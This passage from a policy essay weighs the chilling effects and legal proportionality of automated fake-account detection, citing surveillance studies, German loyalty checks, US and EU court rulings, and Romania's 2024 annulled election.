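| Foreigner living in the country | Most speech rights, but not a right to spend on elections | The extra voices |
| Citizen who runs the network | Anonymity, and some protection even for lies | The extra voices, and also their own if the ban covers every account |
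| Audience | A right to receive foreign material | The posts, unless the operator publishes them openly |

The audience's loss can be larger than the table suggests, because real people join activities that fake accounts start. In July 2018 Facebook removed "Resisters", a page that fake accounts had set up, and its listing for a protest in Washington against a white nationalist rally. Administrators of five genuine pages had been helping to host the event, and about 2,600 users had said they were interested. Facebook was right about the page, but local activists were angry because the protest was theirs and the announcement made it look like a foreign invention.

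Wrongly removing a real person's account harms both the owner and readers. The owner loses an audience, years of posts and perhaps the only way of reaching some friends. Readers lose a genuine opinion, and the view it expressed looks less popular than it is. If a platform makes this mistake often enough, and mostly with one community, it distorts readers' sense of public opinion, as a network of fake personas does by making a view look more popular than it is.

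### How people come to hold back

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or association for fear of being watched, flagged or punished. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explained in 1978 why even a well-aimed rule can deter lawful speech. Officials make mistakes, so people who intend to stay within the law still run some risk. Someone who values posting a comment at *v* and expects a penalty of size *c* with probability *q* will hold back if *q* × *c* is greater than *v*. False positives raise *q* for innocent people. Vague rules also raise it, because activists can't tell whether using an agreed script counts as "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". A severe enough penalty can deter people even when *q* is tiny.

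American courts are reluctant to hear lawsuits based only on fear of surveillance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), protesters challenged the US Army's monitoring of civilian politics. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because the protesters had shown only that the monitoring existed, not that it had harmed or specifically threatened them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court ruled that lawyers and journalists could not sue over surveillance they could not prove, even though they had taken costly precautions against it. A plaintiff must show an "objective" chill, meaning that the policy would lead a reasonable person in that position to stay silent. Monitoring that never leads to a known penalty is therefore the hardest kind to challenge, whether or not it changes what people write.

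### What the early studies measured

Jon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, looked for a change in behaviour after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. Penney tracked monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. Views had been rising before June 2013, but then fell by between 20% and 30%, depending on the comparison, and continued to decline. Articles on less sensitive topics showed no similar change.

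This is good evidence that something changed in mid-2013, and the comparison articles make a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic an unlikely explanation. But interest in terrorism follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised views before they fell. Penney also measured what people read rather than what they said, and people who avoid an article on car bombs may still argue about politics as freely as before.

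In an experiment reported in *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 American internet users an invented Facebook post about air strikes on Islamic State. Some had first read a reminder that the government may monitor what people do online. She then asked the participants how willing they were to comment on, share or like the post, and what they thought most Americans believed.

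The reminder's effect depended on participants' other beliefs. Those who thought surveillance was justified became less willing to speak if they also felt that most people disagreed with them. Those who thought it was unjustified did not change in this way. The study measured only what people said they would do about one post, and the effect appeared in only part of a sample of 255, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

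In Stoycheff's experiment, a reminder of surveillance made some people more sensitive to what they took to be the majority opinion. If the finding holds, visible monitoring meant to counter persona networks could make their false consensus more effective at silencing people who disagree, at least until the monitoring removes it. Nobody has tested this directly.

### Germany's loyalty checks

Militant democracy has its own history of mass screening. On 28 January 1972 Chancellor Willy Brandt and the heads of the West German states agreed to keep opponents of the constitution out of public service. The agreement, which critics called the *Radikalenerlass* or "radicals decree", changed no law, since civil servants already owed loyalty to the constitution, but it made background checks routine. Before hiring a teacher, a postman or a train driver, an authority asked the domestic intelligence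 service whether it had anything on the applicant. If it did, the authority could hold a hearing and reject the applicant if it doubted their loyalty. Membership of a legal party could be enough to raise that doubt.

Each state kept its own records, so the national totals are estimates, and published figures differ. German accounts most often give figures of about 3.5 million checks, 11,000 proceedings, 1,250 rejected applicants and 260 dismissals. On these figures, authorities rejected roughly one applicant for every 2,800 checks.

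The number of rejections doesn't measure how many people avoided political activity because of the checks, though defenders could cite the low number as proof that officials had used the checks carefully. Critics said that students were avoiding left-wing groups, petitions and demonstrations to protect their chances of a teaching career. A student who stayed away left no file, and would have counted in the statistics as somebody who passed. Similarly, the number of accounts a detection system suspends doesn't measure how many people hold back because they are monitored.

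Dorothea Vogt lost her job because of the checks. She taught German and French at a secondary school in Lower Saxony and belonged to the German Communist Party (DKP), a legal successor to the banned KPD. The authorities suspended her in 1986 and later dismissed her, although nobody had complained about her lessons. In *Vogt v. Germany* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held by ten votes to nine that Germany had violated her freedom of expression and association.

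The majority accepted that Germany, after Weimar, had good reason to want a democracy that could defend itself, and that it could demand loyalty from its officials. But it found the demand too absolute, because German courts applied it to every civil servant, whatever the job, and drew no line between work and private life. Vogt had not used her classroom for propaganda or made anti-constitutional statements outside it. Dismissal also meant she would probably never teach in a state school again, and Germany had few other schools. By the time of the judgment, Lower Saxony had abandoned the loyalty checks and reinstated her.

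The vote was close, and the court did not condemn screening itself. Its reasoning is still relevant to persona detection because Germany had inferred what Vogt might do from a lawful association, much as a detector infers from a cluster of similar posts that an account is fake. *Vogt* suggests that such an inference can justify a closer look at the individual but not, by itself, a severe penalty.

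### Foreign scholars in the United States

The best recent evidence that people hold back comes from an American trial, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. After a nine-day hearing, the federal judge William Young (2025) found that two cabinet secretaries had set out to chill the speech of foreign students and academics who supported the Palestinians.

In March 2025 officials at the Department of Homeland Security told its intelligence office to review the names on Canary Mission, a website with profiles of more than 5,000 people it accuses of hating the United States, Israel or Jews. The office moved analysts from counterterrorism and cyber units for the work. Nobody defined what "supporting terrorist organizations" meant. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names, and officials sent some of the reports to the State Department, which could revoke a visa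 or declare a permanent resident deportable. Agents then arrested several people in public, including Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student who had co-written an opinion piece.

The judge thought the officials' purpose was to make examples of a few foreign supporters of the Palestinians and frighten everyone else. He called this "more invidious" than a plan to deport every such supporter, which he did not find. In the earlier formula, the officials kept *q* low and made *c* very large.

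Witnesses described what they had given up. Nadje Al-Ali, a professor at Brown University, stopped signing open letters and attending protests, turned down a public leadership role and dropped research on Palestine. Another professor withheld an article she had drafted about Öztürk's arrest. Bernhard Nickel of Harvard cancelled a trip to see his terminally ill brother abroad. Government lawyers argued that these fears were self-imposed and quoted Søren Kierkegaard's remark that anxiety is "the dizziness of freedom". Young replied that people who left their writing unpublished and dying relatives unvisited had an odd kind of freedom.

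The testimony is better evidence than a survey answer, since the witnesses named particular things they had stopped doing and faced cross-examination. But the plaintiffs chose the witnesses, so the testimony can't show how many scholars reacted the same way. The Middle East Studies Association, one of the plaintiffs, reported lower projected membership and fewer submissions for its annual meeting. These declines suggest a wider effect but may also have other causes.

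The government also had a serious legal argument, since nobody is entitled to a visa and the Supreme Court had allowed the deportation of former Communists in *Harisiades v. Shaughnessy* (1952). Young admitted that the question was complex and that the Court had not overruled *Harisiades*. He distinguished it because in that case Congress had made findings about a specific organisation that advocated violent revolution, whereas the scholars belonged to no such group. He ruled that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens.

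That ruling is still under appeal. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Young declared the policy unconstitutional on 22 January 2026 and set it aside. He also gave members of the two associations a quick way to challenge a change in their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that remedy. By late November both sides had filed all their briefs and were waiting for a hearing date.

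A second judge reached a similar result on 28 August 2026, when Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, ruled for Stanford University's student newspaper and struck down parts of the deportation provisions. She noted that foreign staff members had resigned, refused assignments and asked the editors to take articles down, according to The Free Speech Center's *Trump cannot deport students for criticizing Israel, judge rules* (2026). Wise also found the rules too vague, because people had to guess what American foreign policy was to know what they could safely say. The government has appealed, and Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal* reports that the appeals court agreed to hear the case quickly.

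Neither case was about software that looks for fake accounts. Officials in the Boston case worked from lists of real people whose names they already knew. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represents three trade unions in a third lawsuit that comes closer. EFF's *United Auto Workers v. U.S. Department of State* (2025) describes a programme that uses AI to monitor what foreigners lawfully in the country post online. The unions' amended complaint, which EFF (2026) has made public, alleges that people are deleting accounts, making public ones private and erasing old posts. According to EFF, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case proceed on 1 October 2026, but these are still allegations. If the case reaches trial, it may produce the first detailed public record of how such monitoring works and how people respond.

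### When the network does the silencing

Supporters of strong defence can argue that covert influence also chills speech. If fear of a hostile official keeps people quiet, so does fear of a hostile crowd, and a network of fake personas can produce that crowd. Netanel argues that a militant democracy should press platforms to stop spreading certain material, including coordinated personal attacks meant to silence their victims. On this view, a state that leaves such networks alone in the name of free speech protects the attackers' speech at the expense of their victims'.

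There is evidence that online abuse makes people hold back. For *The Chilling* (2021), a UNESCO study, Julie Posetti and colleagues surveyed 901 journalists in 125 countries. Of the women, 73% said they had experienced online violence in their work, 30% said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media, and 20% said they had withdrawn from all online interaction. The journalists chose whether to take part, so these shares may be too high for the profession as a whole. Many could not tell who had attacked them, and the survey can't show how much of the abuse came from fake accounts.

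The Philippine journalist Maria Ressa could trace some of the online abuse she received. In 2016 her news site, Rappler, reported on a network of 26 fake Facebook accounts that spread messages favourable to President Rodrigo Duterte. Afterwards, she received as many as 90 hostile messages an hour. Ressa kept publishing and later shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Her case proves that such networks exist and try to intimidate people, but the people they succeeded in intimidating are much harder to find.

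European law can take this harm into account more easily than American law. Kenyon explains in *Democratic Freedom of Expression and Disinformation* that states bound by the European Convention must refrain from censorship and also regulate private parties who threaten other people's freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. A European state could therefore have a duty to act against a network that drives journalists offline. The same duty would support a remedy for a real person whose account a platform closed by mistake. As Kenyon describes current First Amendment case law, a government has no duty to do either, and on some readings may not be allowed to.

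The two kinds of fear affect different people, so they do not cancel each other out. A journalist under attack may post more once a platform removes her attackers, while an immigrant who learns how the platform found them may post less. Defenders looking for harassment can also focus on a definite target and the messages sent to that target. A search that starts from a victim's complaint has to examine far fewer bystanders than one that scans everyone who discusses an election.

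### What nobody has measured

None of this evidence measures how much bot detection chills speech, so a 20% or 30% drop in Wikipedia traffic should not be used to forecast its effect. Penney studied a reaction to secret surveillance by a spy agency, Stoycheff tested the effect of a reminder about government monitoring, and the scholars feared deportation. Losing an account is a much smaller penalty, and many users may not know that a detector exists. Some may even speak more freely if they trust a platform to keep fake accounts out.

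A platform could measure whether people post less about politics after being wrongly flagged as fake. Suppose X, which already makes flagged users prove they are human, flags every account that scores above a fixed threshold. Accounts just above and just below the threshold should be very similar, except that only those above it had to take the test. Researchers could compare how often the real users in each group posted about politics over the following months. If those who passed the test posted less than those who never had to take it, the difference would be a fair estimate of how much the test discouraged political posting by people the system had wrongly suspected.

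That comparison would still miss people who were never near the threshold but had heard about the test and become more careful. To measure this effect, a platform would have to introduce detection in some places before others, or announce it to only some users. Outside researchers can't do either without the company's help.

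## What does proportionality require of a detection system?

A detector that flags two real people for every fake account may be accurate enough to choose which accounts a reviewer opens first, but not to decide which accounts a platform suspends. Courts handle such differences with the proportionality test, which requires a stronger justification the more a measure takes from people. German judges developed the test from nineteenth-century Prussian police law, and courts across Europe now use it to review most restrictions of rights.

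### The five steps

Suppose a European legislature orders large platforms to find persona networks and suspend their accounts. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), a case about copyright filters, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how it reviews laws of this kind.

Any restriction needs a lawful basis, and the law itself has to define how far the restriction goes. Legislators may use fairly open terms so that the law keeps up with technology, but they also have to set clear and precise rules, especially where the process is automated. *Mapping Report D2.1* (Fahy, Toepoel and van Hoboken, 2025) points out that EU legislation does not define disinformation. The European Commission's working definition covers false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive or for gain and that may cause public harm. A ban on secretly running several accounts as different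 people would be easier to define than disinformation.

The restriction also needs a legitimate aim. The European Convention on Human Rights has a closed list of aims that can justify restricting free expression. It includes national security, the prevention of disorder and the rights of others, but not the quality of public debate. Lahmann and colleagues conclude that a state may not restrict information just because it is false, or to prevent an unspecified "public harm". A government would probably have to invoke national security to justify restricting a foreign network, and other people's right to free elections to justify restricting a domestic one. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is less strict and allows restrictions for any objective of general interest that the EU recognises.

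Suitability means that the measure has to help achieve the aim. Judges rarely strike down a law at this step, because a partial contribution is enough.

Necessity requires the legislature to choose the mildest measure that works. Poland proposed that platforms should only have to seek licences and remove files after the owner complained. The CJEU agreed that this would restrict speech less but rejected it, saying without citing evidence that it would protect copyright less well. A government that wanted to suspend accounts could likewise say that labelling them would work less well, so the necessity test protects users less than its name suggests.

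At the last step, balancing, a measure fails if the harm it does is out of proportion to what it achieves, even if nothing milder would work.

### Where American courts differ

American courts apply different tests to different kinds of speech restrictions. If a rule restricts speech because of its content, they usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would be enough. Otherwise they apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

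The choice of test often decides the case, and courts could apply either test to a ban on fake personas. In *Alvarez*, the case about false claims to military medals, four justices applied the stricter test. Two others applied a middle test, and Justice Stephen Breyer noted that the Court had sometimes called it "proportionality".

American judges are also more reluctant to take the last step, weighing a law's benefits against its harms. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty, the government proposed deciding whether speech deserved protection by weighing its value against its social costs. The Supreme Court called this "startling and dangerous", because the First Amendment already reflects a judgement that free speech is worth its costs. An American government therefore can't justify an overbroad law simply by showing that it does more good than harm.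 The First Amendment doesn't bind platforms, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to enforce their own terms proportionately.

### What courts have demanded of automated systems

Under EU law, airlines must send booking data about everyone who flies into or out of the EU to a government unit in the member state concerned. Software compares the data with databases of wanted people and with fixed criteria for spotting possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights group challenged this system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* the CJEU (2022) had to consider the software's high error rate. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the software had been wrong about at least five out of every six people it identified. Its precision was therefore at most 17%, about half the 31% precision of the detector in the earlier example.

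The judges did not think this made the system unsuitable, because it had already helped to identify some dangerous passengers. But they held that its suitability depended mainly on people checking the matches properly afterwards. Authorities may not take a decision that significantly affects a passenger based on automated processing alone. Reviewers need clear and objective criteria, and they must drop any match that does not raise reasonable suspicion. The unit must also regularly revise the software's criteria to reduce false positives.

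The CJEU ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review. It relied partly on the wording of the directive, which requires "pre-determined" criteria, so the ruling does not ban machine learning from all screening. The court also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, a reviewer can't check the match properly and the passenger can't challenge it in court. That reasoning applies beyond the directive, for example to a platform that lets its detector retrain itself every night to keep up with operators. Freezing each version and testing it before use would solve only part of the problem, since a frozen model can still be opaque.

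A detection system's criteria may not rest on political opinions, ethnic origin or trade union membership, even indirectly through neutral wording. A state could hardly meet that standard with the Telegram detector that wrongly flagged many Iran-aligned channels but no Israeli ones.

The judges also limited the scale of the screening. According to *CJEU Case C-817/19* (2022), a summary by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, they held that fighting ordinary crime could not justify so serious an intrusion. For flights within the EU, a state may screen every passenger only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise it must limit screening to routes or airports for which it has specific indications. By analogy, a state with signs of an operation against a particular vote might scan accounts that discuss that vote, but not everybody on the platform all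 year round.

The copyright case is in some ways a closer parallel because it was about speech. Under a 2019 directive, large platforms are liable for infringing uploads unless they make best efforts to keep out works that owners have identified, and in practice they need filters to do so. The CJEU upheld the rule because of its safeguards. It repeated that a filter which might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content would violate freedom of expression. Users must have access to a complaints procedure with human review and to a court. The law may not require a platform to block material if the platform would have to assess independently whether it was unlawful.

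That last condition is a serious obstacle to ordering platforms to block fake personas automatically. A copyright filter compares an upload with a work the owner has identified. Nobody can supply a reference copy of an invented person, so the platform nearly always has to make its own assessment. The exception is when a finished investigation has produced a list, such as the accounts that operators of the Russian bot farm registered through two email domains.

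Police in the German state of Hesse ran Palantir software on their own databases in about 14,000 cases a year, some 12,000 of them as a precaution against future crimes. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court declared that precautionary power unconstitutional, along with a similar one in Hamburg that the police had never used. The court treated the analysis as a separate intrusion even when the police had collected the data lawfully, because software can combine old records into new profiles and new suspicions.

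Under the ruling, the police need stronger reasons the more data they use and the more freely they search it. A serious intrusion requires at least an "identifiable danger" to something as weighty as life, liberty or the security of the state. Specific facts must point to a type of incident, a foreseeable period and particular people. The police may not search large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless they have specific grounds or the law strictly limits their methods.

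A search for persona networks is usually open in this way, because investigators do not know beforehand who belongs to the network. However, the Federal Constitutional Court considered the intrusion smaller if the computer checks people within seconds and nothing further happens to those who do not match. It also allowed the police to use self-learning systems if they have special procedural safeguards. DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities, called on the intelligence services as well as the police to respect the ruling. GFF, the civil rights group that brought the complaints, lists two more, against laws in Bavaria and Hesse, as pending.

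### The 31% detector on a ladder of measures

The detector in the earlier example flagged 144,500 accounts, of which 45,000 were fake and 99,500 belonged to real people. Let *b* be the good that a measure does when it hits a fake account, and *c* the harm that it does when it hits a real person. Acting on the flags does more good than harm only if

precision × *b* > (1 − precision) × *c*, which means that precision > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

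If suspending a real person does as much harm as suspending a fake does good, the detector needs a precision above 50%. If the harm is ten times the good, it needs 91%. A precision of 31% is enough only for measures that do less than half as much harm to a real person as they do good against a fake. Courts do not calculate like this, and nobody can measure the harm or the good exactly, but the calculation shows how quickly the required precision rises as measures become harsher.

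| Measure | What a wrongly flagged person loses | Is 31% precision acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal triage | Little, if reviewers read only public posts | Yes for a platform; the police also need grounds for the search |
| Request to verify | A few minutes, or their anonymity | Yes, if the test does not ask for a name |
| Label | Credibility | No |
| Reduced reach | Part of their audience, perhaps without knowing | No |
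| Suspension | Their voice on the platform | No |
| Referral to prosecutors | Privacy, legal costs, perhaps a search of their home | No, and higher precision would not be enough |

The case for using the detector in triage is strong, because the CJEU accepted a less precise system for choosing which passengers to examine. The comparison has limits, because the CJEU was considering terrorism and serious crime, which are graver threats than posts about data centres.

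Asking people to verify themselves can be almost harmless or very intrusive. Solving a puzzle takes a minute, but a dissident may leave the platform rather than upload a passport. Courts have recently accepted some compulsory checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify visitors' ages. In *Russmedia* (2025), the CJEU required online marketplaces to check an advertiser's identity before publishing an advertisement with sensitive personal data, after someone posted a false advertisement offering a woman's sexual services. Both courts were responding to a specific risk, to children in the first case and to the person in the advertisement in the second. Neither ruling supports demanding a passport from people because their political posts resemble other people's.

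The detector stops being acceptable when it is used to label accounts. A flag raises the probability that an account is fake from 0.5% to 31%, so a label reading "probably part of a network" would be wrong about 69% of the accounts that carried it. Because it would usually mislead readers, such a label is hard to justify at the suitability step, before anyone weighs the embarrassment to real users. A label that gave the true probability would be accurate, but most readers would probably still treat the account as suspect.

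Reducing a user's reach spares them the public accusation of a label, but they may not know about the restriction and so can't appeal against it. The Federal Constitutional Court treats secret intrusions as more serious for this reason. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they demote a user's posts. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against X for making the account of a Dutch researcher, Danny Mekić, harder to find without properly telling him why. Even if a platform notified every affected user, relying on this detector would lead it to demote more than two real people for every fake persona.

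Suspension at 31% would fail under both CJEU rulings, because the detector does not adequately separate lawful accounts from unlawful ones and nobody has checked its results. A referral to prosecutors would need evidence of an offence, such as fraud, threats or breaking sanctions. Even a perfect detector could only show that one operator runs several accounts, which in most places is not a crime by itself.

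### When human review helps

Platforms and governments often respond to such figures by promising that a person will check every flag. How much this review helps depends on what information the reviewer can see.

Suppose reviewers see only the posts the detector analyzed. They confirm 90% of the fakes but also judge 60% of the real accounts to be fake, because activists who share a script look coordinated. The platform then acts against 40,500 fakes and 59,700 real people, and precision rises only from 31% to 40%. Now suppose reviewers can also see devices and login records, and they confirm 90% of the fakes but misjudge only 1% of the real accounts. Precision reaches 98%, as it did with the independent second detector in the earlier example.

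The precision of human review depends on how much more often reviewers confirm flagged fakes than flagged real accounts. For 95% of confirmed accounts to be fake, reviewers must be 42 times as likely to confirm a fake account as a real one. Reviewers who only reread the same posts are unlikely to manage that, however careful they are, because the real accounts were flagged for posts that look suspicious. Passenger screening has an advantage because an officer can check a matching name against a passport and a date of birth.

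Lahmann and colleagues warn that reviewers may also trust a computer's output too readily (automation bias) or follow its advice mainly when it fits what they already believe (selective adherence). They think a system built only to monitor can set off aggressive measures in this way, because officials who receive a warning feel pressure to act on it.

European courts have begun to look at what human review amounts to in practice. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that people subject to such decisions can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Both cases applied data protection rules for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it is not settled that every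 account suspension qualifies. If a suspension does qualify, approval by a moderator who clears hundreds of flags an hour would not make it a human decision.

### Are mistakes cheap to undo?

Defenders of fast action can answer much of this well by pointing out that a platform can restore a wrongly suspended account with a click, after the owner has lost a few days of posting, but can't undo a persona network's effect on people who have already voted. If mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, *c* is small, and a less precise detector will do. This argument is strong for most of the year, at least where appeals are quick and somebody competent reads them.

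Review after suspension is a much weaker safeguard in the last week of a campaign. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each of the 144,500 flagged accounts, the work takes about 24,000 hours, or 600 people working full-time for that week. A volunteer whose account the platform suspends on Monday and restores eight days later cannot use it for the rest of the campaign. Poland raised this problem in the copyright case, arguing that a post could lose all its interest before anyone saw it. The CJEU pointed to complaints procedures that work "without undue delay", but set no deadline. Under the Digital Services Act, independent dispute bodies normally have up to 90 days to decide. The European Court of Human Rights has long recognised that news is "a perishable commodity", and campaign posts lose their value even faster.

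Mistakes may also affect one side more than the other, because detectors tend to flag people who act together. If a platform wrongly suspended a thousand accounts, 300 of them could belong to one candidate's volunteers who had all posted the same appeal. A thousand wrongful suspensions scattered across the country would probably not change the result of an election.

A fake persona is also worth most to its operators in that week, so both *b* and *c* rise, and the deadline alone does not show which rises more. But platforms can no longer argue that mistakes are reversible. In the final days, a platform should therefore suspend accounts only on evidence that would justify a permanent suspension, such as shared devices or registration records. It can prepare by investigating suspicious clusters in the months before, when a wrongly suspended user still has time to appeal.

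### What the test cannot settle

Even with perfect figures for precision, judges would have to compare two very different harms. Wrongly suspending a user definitely harms a particular person. A persona network may give millions of people a slightly false idea of what others think, though none of them could prove a loss. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in 1988 that such balancing was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy".

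The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy tried to make balancing more exact. In his scheme, judges rate the harm on each side as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4), then multiply that rating by how certain the harm is. Certainty counts as 1 if the evidence is reliable, ½ if the harm is plausible and ¼ if it is only not evidently false. If the two rights matter equally in the abstract, the side with the higher score wins. Silencing a real campaigner in the final week is serious and certain, so it scores 4. A judge who thinks the network's effect is moderate and plausible scores it 1 and protects the campaigner. A judge who thinks the effect is serious and certain scores it 4, which produces a tie, and Alexy leaves ties to the legislature. The scheme makes the judges' disagreement easier to see, but it doesn't determine which ratings are right.

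It also leaves out the number of people affected. If judges multiply a tiny harm by ten million readers, the harm from the network will almost always outweigh the harm from acting against it, much as a grave enough *G* could justify nearly anything under *Dennis*. If they refuse to add small harms together, they may never act against a network that misleads everyone a little. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician trapped in great pain under equipment at a television station, whose colleagues can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match. Most people would interrupt it at once, however many viewers were watching. This suggests that many small losses don't simply add up to outweigh one large one.

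One reply to Scanlon's example is that when a platform sets its detector's threshold, nobody knows yet whom it will wrongly suspend. Every user gains a little from more honest debate and runs a small risk, much as everyone accepts some danger on the roads to travel faster. Many users might reasonably agree to that. But the risk is not equal. An exile or an activist may be many times more likely to lose an account than a neighbour who takes no part in public debate, and gains no more from the removal of the fakes.

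## What happened when Romania annulled an election over coordinated accounts?

In December 2024, two days before a presidential runoff, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, partly because coordinated TikTok accounts had promoted the candidate who won the first round. This was a far harsher measure than suspending accounts, and more than nine million people had already voted.

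### From the first round to the annulment

Călin Georgescu, an independent who praised Vladimir Putin and Romania's wartime dictator Ion Antonescu, won the first round on 24 November with 22.94% of the vote. He had not taken part in any televised debates. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, came second, about 2,700 votes ahead of the Social Democratic prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Polls had put Georgescu below 1% at the start of November and at 10.6% just before the vote, less than half the share he won.

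On 28 November President Klaus Iohannis convened the Supreme Council of National Defence to review intelligence on the campaign. After a losing candidate complained, the Constitutional Court ordered a recount, and on 2 December it confirmed the result. Bianca Selejan-Guțan points out in *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the judges knew about the meeting but did not ask for the classified material.

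Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes on 4 December, and new complaints followed. On 5 December the court announced that it would consider the complaints after the runoff. The next day it took up the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the election. Romanians abroad had already started voting in the runoff. Iohannis, whose term was due to end on 21 December, stayed in office.

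### What the intelligence services alleged

*Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024), from the domestic Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI), described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these accounts, 797 dated from 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. Organisers used a Telegram channel to tell supporters which videos to share, which hashtags to add, and how to alter a copied video so that TikTok would treat it as original.

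These accounts were coordinated, but most of the evidence does not show that they were fake. TikTok told the authorities that 1,183 accounts had put the same Georgescu hashtag in all their videos. It found that 76 existed only to promote him, and linked most of the others to real people who had posted voluntarily. The SRI's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) adds that TikTok found no bot farm on its platform and no technical traces connecting the devices. The company thought the participants were basically "coordinated volunteers". The SRI treated their separate internet addresses as a sign of a deliberate method, but thousands of real supporters would also have separate addresses.

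The best evidence of fake personas comes from the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*. About 130 influencers posted videos under the hashtag "balance and verticality", describing an ideal president without naming anyone. Other accounts, some of which looked fake, then named Georgescu in the comments. Most of the influencers did not know whom they were promoting. The ministry found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to election day, and the surge in views came afterwards. Neither the ministry nor the SRI described any use of AI in Georgescu's campaign.

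The evidence about money was stronger. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. TikTok confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir, a programmer with links to cryptocurrency firms, had paid users who promoted Georgescu $381,000 in the month before the vote. The SRI also reported that a South African company had offered influencers €1,000 to share a video.

The intelligence services were vague about foreign involvement. The SRI wrote that a state actor had "allegedly" coordinated the accounts, but did not name the state. It counted more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems and thought the methods suggested a state-sponsored attacker, but admitted it had no clear data on who was responsible or what effect the attacks had. The Romanian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) explained how Russia usually interferes in elections and why it would target Romania,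 without mentioning Georgescu. The Interior Ministry came closest to accusing Russia when it called the influencer campaign "identical" to one Russia had run in Ukraine.

### Who paid for the influencers?

That comparison soon looked much weaker. In December the investigative outlet Snoop.ro reported that tax officials had traced the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party (PNL), a member of the governing coalition with its own presidential candidate. The videos had 2.4 million views, according to Euronews (2024), which relayed the report. The PNL's agency, Kensington Communication, denied promoting Georgescu. It said that its hashtag was "balance and sincerity" and that someone changed it, along with parts of the brief, on the platform that recruited the influencers (Spotmedia, *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*).

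If Kensington is right, somebody hijacked the campaign. The hijacker could have been a Russian operator, a Romanian one or an employee of the platform. But if a Romanian party had paid for the videos, the campaign's resemblance to Russian methods was poor evidence of Russian control.

Later investigations strengthened the case against Georgescu's backers more than the case against Russia. VSquare reported that by about May 2025 his main supporter had been formally accused of buying votes, but nobody had proved the Russian influence that the SRI had suggested. That month, according to Ernst's *Romania reportedly holds hard evidence of Russian interference in 2024 presidential elections*, the French outlet Mediapart cited unnamed French officials who said the SRI had traced the cyberattacks to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This may well be true, but tracing an attack on a server does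 not show who ran a TikTok account. ITMania also reported that Romania's Special Telecommunications Service, which centralised the results, said no vulnerability had affected the correctness of the vote.

### The judges' reasoning

The Constitutional Court held that voters have a right to accurate information about candidates and to protection from unjustified influence on their vote through "unlawful and disproportionate acts". It found that one candidate's supporters had exploited the platforms' algorithms and omitted the labels that election law requires on campaign material, which misled voters.

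The judges' second argument, about equality, was that hidden use of digital technology and AI had given this candidate an unfair advantage over the others. They also found that his declaration of zero spending could not be true for such a large campaign. Dobrescu (2025), in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*, adds that they relied on national sovereignty, which they believed obliges the state to prevent unjustified interference in elections.

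The right to protection from manipulation could become very broad, since all campaigning tries to influence votes. It is more workable if limited to unlawful acts, such as breaking the labelling and spending rules. But the declassified notes contained little support for the judges' finding about AI, and the judges did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed.

The judges did not explicitly mention foreign influence in their ruling, according to the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Many commentators, including Marcia, nevertheless describe the ruling as a response to Russian hybrid attacks.

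### When a court may annul an election

The Venice Commission declined to judge the Romanian decision and instead set out general conditions, in January 2025:

1. Annulment must be a last resort, and the irregularities must be serious enough that they may have affected the outcome.
2. If a court can annul an election on its own initiative at all, the law must say so clearly and limit the power to exceptional cases.
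3. The candidates affected must be able to submit evidence and arguments.
4. The court must identify the violations and, if it acted on its own initiative, explain why it believes they may have changed the result.
5. It may not rely solely on classified intelligence.

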